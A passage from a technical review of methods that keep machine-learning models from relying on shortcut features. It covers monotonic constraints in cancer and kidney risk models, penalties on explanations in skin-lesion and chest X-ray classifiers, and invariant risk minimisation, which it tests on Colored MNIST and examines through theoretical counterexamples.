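- the gap between their SHAP values, which divide one patient's prediction into a contribution from each feature

All three distances were highest for the smallest training sets, fell as the sets grew, and then levelled off above zero. The constraints evidently still change predictions when data are plentiful. The size of their effect is harder to tell, because two unconstrained models would also differ somewhat, and Vallon and colleagues don't report by how much. They suggest that random variation inflates the distances for small training sets.

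The team could have used the same baseline to check spread. It had 300 models of each kind at every size, but it compared only constrained models with unconstrained ones.

### Six clinicians and 216 patients

Vallon and colleagues also wanted to know whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. If they could, developers might train risk models on clinicians' preferences, much as they train chatbots on people's preferences between answers.

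Six clinicians judged 36 patients each, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw a bar chart of SHAP values from each of two models, showing the five most important features and whether each raised or lowered predicted survival. They chose the prediction they thought was better without knowing how the models differed. The models were trained on only 400 patients, a size at which they performed similarly but behaved differently. To make the differences easier to see, the team used nine pairs of models from the quarter of runs with the largest SHAP distances, and drew half of the patients from those on whom a pair differed most.

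The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about the same whichever model they chose, at 2.62 and 2.65 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Vallon and colleagues put more weight on the finding that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the SHAP distance for a patient was larger. Each extra unit of distance raised the odds of that choice by about a third (log-odds coefficient 0.2947, p = 0.031). They take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the models differ enough.

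The evidence is weak. If clinicians had guessed when the charts were alike and recognised the constrained model when they differed, they should have chosen it more than half the time overall. They chose it 47.7% of the time on average, and more often as the distance grew, so they tended to prefer the unconstrained model when the distance was small. That is hard to explain except by chance. Only one clinician saw each patient, so the study can't show how much two clinicians would have agreed.

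The charts may have been unsuitable for the task. A monotonic constraint concerns how a prediction changes when a patient's stage or age changes, and a chart for one patient at one stage doesn't show that. An unconstrained model can produce a sensible chart for a patient at stage 2 and still predict better survival at stage 3.

### Moving to another hospital

The test patients in the prostate study were a random fifth of the cohort, diagnosed in the same two years as the training patients. The study therefore measured whether the model obeyed the constraints and how much predictive performance it lost as a result, but not how well it would work on a different population. The team could have tested this at least roughly by holding out one part of the country, since the 23 features included the location of the treating hospital.

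Some developers expect monotonic constraints to help with transfer. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, for instance, gives more stable generalisation across patients and time as one reason for using them. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They used data on 435 patients from a bladder cancer trial at 51 UK sites to predict whether the cancer would return, and took seven constraints from published clinical risk systems.

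They checked the direction of each feature's effect patient by patient, which avoids the averaging in a partial dependence plot. For each patient, they moved one feature to the next-worse value in the data, kept the others fixed, and recorded whether the predicted risk fell. Without constraints, it fell in 74.3% of cases for tumour stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat growth in the bladder lining. The predicted risk never fell when the model was trained with constraints.

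The unconstrained model learned this pattern from the data. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, the least advanced, in 28.4% at stage T1, and in 18.8% of those whose stage was carcinoma in situ. Abbas and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors treated the more advanced cancers more intensively, though they could not separate the effects of treatment and severity in these data. If they are right, the pattern is a shortcut feature and would fail in a clinic where doctors treat these cancers differently.

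When they held out groups of sites in turn, AUC at the unseen sites was 0.721 both with and without the constraints. This tests transfer, but the test may have been easy, since doctors at sites in the same trial may have had similar treatment habits. Koklev's largest dataset provides a comparable test over time, with loans from 2007 to 2015 for training and from 2017 to 2018 for testing. On his large datasets, constraints generally made almost no difference to AUC.

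A constraint can't make a model learn the correct direction from data that show the opposite. If we fit a recurrence rate to each of the three stages in the bladder data and require that the rates never fall with stage, the best least-squares fit is 35.2% for all three, the cohort average. Similarly, in the full model, tumour stage dropped to a median importance rank of 17th out of 18 features, and carcinoma in situ dropped to 18th. Abbas and colleagues say that the constraint "silences" these features and argue that no effect is safer than a reversed one.

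The model kept its AUC by relying on other features. The team had removed the features that directly repeat the stage, but left in one that records whether patients had induction treatment, which may well depend on how severe the cancer was. Some of the unwanted signal may therefore remain, as with the deleted timestamp in the kidney model.

The number of tumours is a more encouraging case. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences in this cohort, as doctors would expect, yet the unconstrained model's predictions still moved the wrong way in 19.7% of cases. Because the constraint agrees with the overall trend in the data, it can correct the model without making it ignore the feature.

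*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) describes a related problem in admissions. Logistic regression remained robust when the distribution of applicants' grade tiers shifted, while other methods became brittle. The paper attributes this to logistic regression's weights, which force the prediction to change whenever a grade changes, whereas XGBoost's monotonic constraints allow it to stay the same.

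### Specifying the whole curve

Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, specify the shape of a feature's effect as well as its direction. Most related methods tell a network which inputs should matter, whereas theirs penalises a network whose partial dependence departs from a known curve g. The loss is

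L = (1 − λ) · L_pred + λ · L_PD

where L_pred is the ordinary mean squared error and

L_PD = (1/M) Σ (PD(vⱼ) − g(vⱼ))²

The penalty compares the two curves at M points, v₁ to v_M. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on the curve. Claes and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and kept the value with the lowest prediction error on validation data. In some runs they gave the network the exact curve. In others they gave only its general form, such as a logarithm, and estimated the constants during training.

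Their main artificial problem has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, of which five have no effect:

y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise

Penalising departures from the sine term during training lowered the networks' error on 10,000 test examples, whether the networks were trained on 300, 150 or 50 examples.

In the shift test, the training and validation data excluded every example with x₀ above 0.75, while the test data covered the full range. The penalty reduced the error in the missing region. It worked much better with comparison points on an even 25 × 25 grid over the full range of x₀ and x₁ than with points at the training examples, none of which were in that region.

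The contrast was sharper in other problems. With real data on the strength of concrete, Claes and colleagues assumed that strength rises with the logarithm of age. They trained on samples no more than 15 days old and tested on 706 samples. Applying the penalty at evenly spaced points gave errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. Applying it at the training examples helped little with 100 samples and did worse than no penalty with fewer. Evidently, a network can follow the right curve on its training data but deviate from it just outside that range.

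Transfer improved much more clearly here than in either cancer study, and the tuning used no labels from the missing region. But the penalty did contain information about that region. When the curve is exact and the points cover the full range, the network receives the correct average response for values of x₀ that it never sees in training. An engineer who knows how concrete hardens can legitimately supply such a curve. The clinicians in the prostate study could say whether survival should rise or fall with PSA, but probably not by how much at each level.

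### When the curve is wrong

Claes and colleagues also tested curves with the wrong formula. In the artificial problem, they replaced sin(πx₀x₁) with a sum of three sine and three cosine waves, sin(2πlx₀x₁) and cos(2πlx₀x₁) for l = 1, 2 and 3. No choice of constants reproduces the true term exactly. The penalty still beat ordinary training at every size, and it also helped when data with x₀ above 0.75 were missing.

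This is a mild test because the wrong formula can closely match the true curve. The true term rises to 10, and a standard Fourier series with these waves stays within about 0.9 of it, less than the noise's standard deviation of 1.

A harder test on the concrete data replaced the logarithm with a square root. If the two curves agree at 1 day and 15 days, the logarithm rises 1.2 times as much between days 15 and 365 as it did between days 1 and 15, and the square root rises 5.3 times as much. With training samples of all ages, the square-root penalty did no better than ordinary training. With only young concrete in training, it did almost as well as the logarithm and clearly better than no penalty, provided that the comparison points covered the full range. The wrong shape may have done so little harm because the penalty only pulls the network towards the curve, and training keeps adjusting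 the curve's constants.

Both wrong curves still resembled the true one, since the square root rises and flattens as the logarithm does. Claes and colleagues did not try a curve that slopes the wrong way, whereas Vallon and colleagues did so with their reversed constraints. The square root's benefit also didn't appear in the ordinary test, which used samples of all ages.

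## Penalties on explanations in image classifiers

Monotonic constraints suit tables of patient data, where a column means the same thing for every patient. In images, the same pixel may show a lesion in one photograph and a ruler in the next, so researchers have instead marked the misleading part of each training image and penalised the network for relying on it. They measure how much a prediction depends on that part using methods for explaining predictions.

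### Right answers and right reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used the *input gradient*, the rate at which a network's output changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay fixed. A map of these rates over the whole image is one kind of *saliency map*, which people read as showing which parts of the image mattered to the prediction.

A person first supplies a mask A, where Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel j of image n should not matter and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

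L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for image n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k.

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability.
- The second term takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities at each marked pixel and squares it. It is zero when a tiny change to a marked pixel has no effect on that sum. Unmarked pixels add nothing.
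- The third term discourages large network weights θᵢ, as in much ordinary training.

Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients in irrelevant regions but did not reward them in relevant ones, because a good model may have small gradients everywhere when the input is far from the decision boundary. They also chose not to delete the pixels marked as irrelevant, since a person's marking may be partly wrong.

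In the two-weight example, the gradient of f with respect to the scanner mark is w₂ for every patient. Penalizing the square of this gradient is therefore the same as using the earlier penalty λw₂², which gave exactly the right answer in the underspecified case.

The main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A small network scored 96% on the ordinary test images. Ross and colleagues then put a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the shade alone identified the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. With the squares added, the network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on the ordinary digits.

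The held-out images contain the same informative squares, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two loss terms are about equal. Test accuracy also peaked at that point. This rule requires no labels from the target domain.

### Finding another explanation without a mask

In a smaller experiment, two rules separated the classes equally well. Images in one class had four corners of the same colour and three top-middle pixels of different colours, and images in the other class had neither property. The network learned the corner rule on every restart, but learned the other rule when the team penalised reliance on the corners, so F* contained a predictor that training without the penalty never reached.

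Ross and colleagues also used the penalty to search for such predictors without human masks. They trained one model normally and marked the pixels where its gradient was at least some fraction of the largest gradient, often 0.67. They then trained a second model with a penalty on those pixels, added the second model's high-gradient pixels to the mask, and trained a third. They repeated the process until accuracy fell or the explanations stopped changing.

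On the colour images, the second model used the top-middle rule and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey squares, one round of the procedure was enough to recover ordinary test accuracy, although the last model partly relied on the squares again. A subject expert still has to choose among the models. Later methods train deliberately different models together.

### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

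Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, studied a shortcut that occurs in real medical images. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. The team had 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. They used a program to find the patches by detecting areas whose colour differed from typical white skin.

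They penalised *contextual decomposition* scores instead of gradients. This method splits the network's output into β, the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, and γ, everything else, by carrying both parts through the network layer by layer. The added loss is the distance between β and a user-set target, which was zero for the patches. Contextual decomposition can score the joint effect of many pixels, and penalising its scores takes less computation than penalising gradients, which requires the gradient of a gradient.

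The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without patched training images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

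The contextual decomposition penalty improved performance on both test sets, but the gains were small. Leaving the patched images out of training achieved about half the gain on the patch-free images. The input-gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced the team to use small batches and prevented a wide search over settings.

AUC on patch-free images is also a poor test of whether a network uses the patches. A network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer may raise the score of every patch-free image by a similar amount, which leaves their ranking, and so the AUC, almost unchanged.

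In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues used a smaller network and measured accuracy separately for each kind of lesion. Ordinary training classified 55.9% of patch-free benign lesions and 79.6% of cancers correctly. These figures were 67.1% and 63.2% with the input-gradient penalty, and 72.1% and 62.2% with contextual decomposition. Networks trained with either penalty raised fewer false alarms but missed many more cancers. The average of the two accuracies fell from 67.8% to 65.2% with the input-gradient penalty and 67.2% with contextual decomposition, so neither penalty made the network better at telling patch-free lesions apart.

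Neither study could test the most dangerous case, a cancer with a patch beside it, because the collection has no such images. Researchers could test it by pasting patches onto photographs of malignant lesions and counting how many predictions change to benign.

### A zero gradient with full dependence

An input gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, and a shortcut usually involves a large one, such as a patch being present or absent. The two-weight example shows the difference if we allow the model to be nonlinear. Suppose it ignores the disease sign and computes

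f(x) = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

The scanner mark x₂ is always +1 or −1, and the model outputs the same value as the mark, so it fits the training data perfectly. Its gradient with respect to x₂ is (3 − 3x₂²)/2, which is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero even though the model depends only on the scanner mark. In the target domain, where the mark reverses, the model's error is 4.

Heo and colleagues found the same behaviour in a small network with two inputs, one of which it should have ignored. After training with the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was locally insensitive to that input at the training points but curved between them. A strong penalty on the network's weights straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a simpler family of models, that a gradient penalty removes a model's dependence on an irrelevant input only if the whole function is very smooth.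 Such smoothness also limits how sharply the model can respond to the signals it should use.

The choice of which quantity's gradient to penalize also matters. With two classes, let p be the predicted probability of one class and z its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, so at p = 0.99 it is about 1% as large. Penalizing the gradient of the summed log-probabilities avoids this, because that gradient is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z. But it is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty disappears for the images the network is least certain about.

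Heo and colleagues propose altering the marked region during training and minimising the loss under the worst alteration a search can find. This tests larger changes directly. Claes and colleagues similarly got better results when they applied their partial dependence penalty across the whole range of a feature. On the skin lesions, combining the search with the gradient penalty gave 69.6% on patch-free benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers, for an average of 70.0%. On a harder version of the decoy digits, where the misleading region filled half the image, the gradient penalty reached 72.5%, the search 67.6% and the combination 96.9%. The search alone is less effective when there are many marked pixels to alter.

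A large gradient can also be misleading. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a network recognised a camera in a partly blanked-out photograph with a score of 0.9966, although most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera.

### Chest X-rays with reversed correlations

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found evidence against their starting assumption that a wrong saliency map explains why a model fails on other data, and that correcting the map should therefore improve its performance there.

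Each of the two chest X-ray tasks had a deliberate shortcut. In the first task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was which of two sources the image came from. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in testing 90% came from the other. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. The masks marked a central circle in the heart images and, in the pneumonia images, the boxes doctors had drawn around signs of the disease.

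The team compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks:

- *Shuffling* mixes up the pixels outside the mask in every training image.
- *ActDiff* penalises the difference between the network's internal values for the original image and for the shuffled one.
- *Adversarial* training tries to make those internal values indistinguishable to a second network.
- *GradMask* penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two class scores.
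- The input-gradient penalty works as in the decoy-digit experiment.

To score each saliency map, the team selected its highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains. They divided the area shared by the selected pixels and the mask by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The overlaps below use integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. This method would detect the dependence in the example with a zero gradient.

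| Training | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Shuffling | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |

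On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. Its overlap was also lower than that of ordinary training on the two other saliency measures the team tried. On heart images without the shortcut, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. However, maps and performance improved together in an artificial task where the shortcut was a box in one corner.

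Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. Two hospitals' scanners can differ in contrast over the whole image, including the heart, so a mask around the heart doesn't exclude that signal. Rieger and colleagues encountered this problem with digits whose colour indicated the class in training. No mask can separate colour from shape because they occupy the same pixels. Penalising the contributions of single pixels raised accuracy on digits with inverted colours from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%.

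The overlap score is also a limited measure of dependence. It always marks the same number of pixels in an image, so it records where the strongest effects are but not how strong they are. A network could rely much less on the background and still get the same score.

The results provide little evidence about the input-gradient penalty itself. The team searched for λ between 0.0001 and 10 and selected 0.0001 on both tasks, which practically turns the penalty off.

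The gains are also hard to interpret because Viviano and colleagues chose settings and the best training epoch on validation data with the same reversed correlation as the test data. In a further check, they used validation data with the training correlation, fixed λ at 1 and kept the other settings. On the heart images, GradMask still scored higher than ordinary training (0.74 versus 0.64), and shuffling reached 0.78. On pneumonia, GradMask only equalled ordinary training at 0.37, and ActDiff fell to 0.33. A developer who lacks labels from the shifted domain should expect results closer to those from this second check.

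ActDiff's success on pneumonia may not have come from its penalty. A wider search found an AUC of 0.71 with the penalty's weight, λ, at about 10⁻¹². The team suspects that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the boxes are small. But a penalty multiplied by 10⁻¹² can hardly affect training, so the improvement more likely came from a lower learning rate and from choosing the epoch on shifted data. The case still shows that performance can improve without a better saliency map.

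### Shifted backgrounds in 2026

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) avoids masks by training two networks together, one to predict the label and the other to predict a known nuisance, such as the background. The loss penalises overlap between their heatmaps, which are made with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer of a network. This approach requires someone to label the background of each image but not to outline it.

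The hardest test of eX2L uses artificial pictures of four dog breeds. It tests transfer because each breed appears on different backgrounds in training and testing. The best version of eX2L classified 66.3% of images correctly in the worst combination of breed and background, a large gain over the 54.9% for ordinary training.

However, the gain depended on how the team measured overlap. They tried five measures on this task, and three gave worst-group accuracies between 38.0% and 54.1%, below that of ordinary training. The best version also varied more over three seeds than ordinary training did, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points against 2.5.

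eX2L also drew training images equally from every combination of label and background, while ordinary training did not. In early trials on bird photographs, the version that later did best on the dogs reached 85.7% on the worst validation group with balanced sampling and 53.4% without it. Medina and colleagues give no result for ordinary training with balanced sampling in their main comparison. Sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gain on the dogs, since a rival method with the same sampling reached only 54.4%.

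*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also reports strong accuracy on unseen domains, using VLCS, a benchmark that combines several photo collections. The method trains on altered images as well as guiding explanations, so the accuracy can't be attributed to the explanations alone. The paper suggests that noisy saliency maps in cluttered scenes can occasionally amplify spurious correlations, which may account for its weaker results. Both 2026 studies make it more plausible that explanation penalties can help in a new domain, but neither shows how to tell beforehand whether a particular penalty will.

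## Invariance penalties tested on coloured digits and larger benchmarks

Unlike explanation penalties, which need someone to find the misleading signal and mark or label it in the training images, invariance penalties need only a record of where each training example came from. They are based on the idea that a shortcut feature usually predicts the label better in some places than in others, whereas a sign of the disease itself should predict it equally well everywhere.

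*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known method of this kind, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Its motivating example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and green backgrounds is accidental. Developers usually shuffle photographs from all sources together before training, which discards this information. IRM keeps the sources apart and treats each as an *environment*, which may be a place, a period or a way of measuring.

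### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues start from a regression with two inputs. The outcome Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus noise, so X₁ is a cause of the outcome and X₂ is an effect. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is σ², which differs between environments, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

Ŷ = X₁/(σ² + 1) + X₂σ²/(σ² + 1)

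With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. With σ² = 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. If the prediction uses only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both environments, and it stays 1 in any new environment that alters X₂.

To turn this into a general method, IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training has to find a Φ for which one and the same w is the best possible classifier in every training environment:

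minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint requires examples with the same features to have the same average label in every environment where those features occur.

This is a two-level problem. To check the constraint for a single Φ, a program has to solve a separate training problem in each environment, and it has to solve them all again whenever Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

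minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Now Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative measures whether the loss in environment e would fall if every prediction became slightly larger or smaller. When it is zero in all environments, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the loss in any of them. Fixing w at 1 does not restrict linear classifiers, since Φ can absorb any other value. The team also considered penalising the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier, but that distance jumps at the solution they wanted, so it guides gradient descent poorly.

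On artificial regression data with ten-dimensional versions of X₁ and X₂, IRMv1 in most cases recovered the true weights orders of magnitude more accurately than ERM. The team chose λ using one of the three training environments, so this result did not depend on target labels.

### Colored MNIST in numbers

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits in three steps:

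1. Give the digits 0–4 one label and the digits 5–9 the other.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25, so that the shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red or green according to the final label, but use the wrong colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

Colour therefore predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in training, 85% when the training data are pooled, and 10% in the test. In the pooled data, the probability that colour is right and shape is wrong is 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, and the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Colour is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so the most accurate rule always follows colour, and ERM learns that rule.

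*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two values of +1 or −1, one for shape and one for colour. The label is also +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose a predictor multiplies the colour by a number a. The best a is 0.6 in an environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time and 0.8 in one where it matches 90% of the time, so no single value is best in both. If the predictor multiplies the shape instead, the best value is 0.5 in both environments, and the penalty at that value is zero.

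The penalty on colour is small, however. At the compromise a = 0.7, the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, and the penalty is 0.0098λ. The loss summed over the two environments is 0.51 for this colour rule and 0.75 for the shape rule. The shape rule therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 24.

Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies over ten runs, in percent:

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
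|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 raised test accuracy by about 50 points over ERM and came within about six points of a network that never saw colour. Its accuracy varied more between runs than ERM's, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points instead of 0.6. Its invariance was also incomplete, because the most extreme outputs still corresponded to different label probabilities in different environments. The team suspects there were too few examples at those extremes.

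The comparison also favoured IRMv1. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original team chose its ERM settings arbitrarily but tuned IRMv1 by trying random settings and keeping the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment.

Colored MNIST is a case of structural conflict, because the predictor with the best held-out performance must use colour. Avoiding colour lowered IRMv1's accuracy in the training environments by about 17 points. Its success on Colored MNIST is therefore poor evidence that it can select a good predictor from within F*.

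In the two-weight example, IRMv1 doesn't help select between the pairs of weights on the line if both signals match the label in every training environment. Every pair already has zero loss, which rescaling can't reduce, so the penalty is zero for all of them.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for data from several sources, describes a modification for problems in which the invariant features completely determine the label. The modification limits the information that the representation may carry. This limit can't help in the two-weight example either, because the two signals carry the same information.

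### More shortcuts than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked when a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the shortcuts. In their model, a label y of +1 or −1 generates two groups of normally distributed features. The invariant features are centred on yμ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment, and the environmental features are centred on yμₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. The learner receives a mixture of the two groups.

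Let E be the number of training environments and dₑ the number of environmental features. For linear models, they prove the following:

- If E is greater than dₑ, then, apart from degenerate cases, any useful linear representation that satisfies the constraint ignores the environmental features.
- If E is at most dₑ and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some representation uses environmental features, satisfies the constraint, and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore selects the wrong predictor.

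This can happen with two environments and two environmental features, each with variance 1, if μₑ is (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature alone is more informative in one environment than in the other, so a classifier that uses just one of them violates the constraint. But their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments. The best classifier for such a normal variable multiplies it by twice its mean at y = 1, divided by its variance. This gives 3 in both environments, so the sum passes as invariant.

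The sum is also a very good predictor. On its own, it gives the right label about 98% of the time in training, compared with 84% for an invariant feature with mean y and variance 1. If a new environment reverses the means to (−2, −1), the sum is wrong 98% of the time. A third training environment with means (2, 2) would have exposed the problem, because the best multiplier in that environment is 4.

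Colored MNIST has two training environments and only one shortcut, so it meets this threshold. Photographs may differ between hospitals or countries in hundreds of ways, and few datasets come from hundreds of sources. Arjovsky and colleagues also had a theorem that required many environments, but they called it pessimistic because two had been enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that many environments are in fact necessary in their linear model.

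### A predictor that changes outside the training data

More environments may not be enough for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball around the average position of each class in each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples.
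2. For inputs inside a ball, use only the invariant features.
3. For inputs outside every ball, use all the features, as ERM does.

Only the few training examples outside the balls contribute to the penalty, which shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples that fall there. If there are 1,000 environmental features and the balls are 22% wider than the typical distance of an example from its average, the theorem implies that this fraction is no more than about 3 in 100 trillion. No realistic dataset would contain even one example that distinguishes this predictor from the right one.

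In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every input falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the environmental features reverse strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of inputs. This is an extreme form of the compliance problem with other penalties, which also act only at the training points.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective hardly penalises it, so the objective alone cannot guarantee a good predictor. Gradient descent may not find a predictor with such an odd shape, and on Colored MNIST it evidently found something better. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several successors of IRM, including *risk extrapolation*, which penalises differences in average loss between environments.

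### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a problem in a much simpler setting, with one shortcut and any number of environments. They used the two-value version of Colored MNIST, but with shape mispredicting the label only 10% of the time. Colour mispredicts it with probability β, which is 0.20 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Since shape is the stronger signal in both, one would expect the penalty to work easily.

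Suppose that the predictor outputs a when shape and colour both indicate +1, and b when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. In the mirror-image cases it outputs −a and −b. The derivative in IRMv1 is zero when the average of prediction times label equals the average squared prediction, which works out as

a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1) = a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β)

Each side is a straight-line function of β. If the two sides agree at two values of β, they agree at all of them, so further environments add no new requirement. Equating the terms in β gives

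b − a = 0.8(b − a)(b + a)

so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. The remaining terms then leave four solutions:

- a = b = 0, which always outputs zero
- a = b = 0.8, which uses shape and ignores colour
- a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which uses both
- a = 0.294 and b = 0.956, which also uses both

The last two depend on colour yet have zero penalty in every environment, because IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. In an environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the average label is 0 when shape and colour both indicate +1, so an output of 0.956 is far too high. When only shape indicates +1, the average label is 0.976, so an output of 0.294 is far too low. Rescaling the outputs would reduce one error but increase the other, and these effects cancel on average.

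With a very large λ, IRMv1 selects whichever of the four solutions has the lowest training loss. Here that is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which depends on colour more heavily than ERM does:

| Share of colours that are wrong | ERM | Shape only | IRMv1, large λ | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

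In this example, the harm is to the predictors' confidence. All of them except the last follow the shape when making a yes-or-no decision, so each of those is right 90% of the time in every environment. The harm to confidence would matter to a clinic that acts on predicted risks, but not to anyone who only counts correct labels.

Neural networks trained on actual coloured digits with these probabilities showed a weaker version of the failure. Over 100 runs with random settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. When Kamath and colleagues gave the network shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-value version, IRMv1 looked worse than ERM.

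Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that a linear penalty can be zero for a predictor that isn't invariant, but left open whether the rest of the objective would always exclude such predictors. The counterexample shows that it does not always exclude them. The original two-level problem, with no restriction on w, does select the shape rule in this example.

Even that version can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, either of two inputs supports an invariant predictor, and IRM selects the one with the lower training loss, although its loss is higher in some unseen environments. Requiring equal loss in every environment would fix the problem in this example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an objective that, under stated assumptions, converges to the best of the predictors with equal loss in all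 domains. However, in the regression with X₁ and X₂, the correct predictor has an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so requiring equal loss would exclude it.

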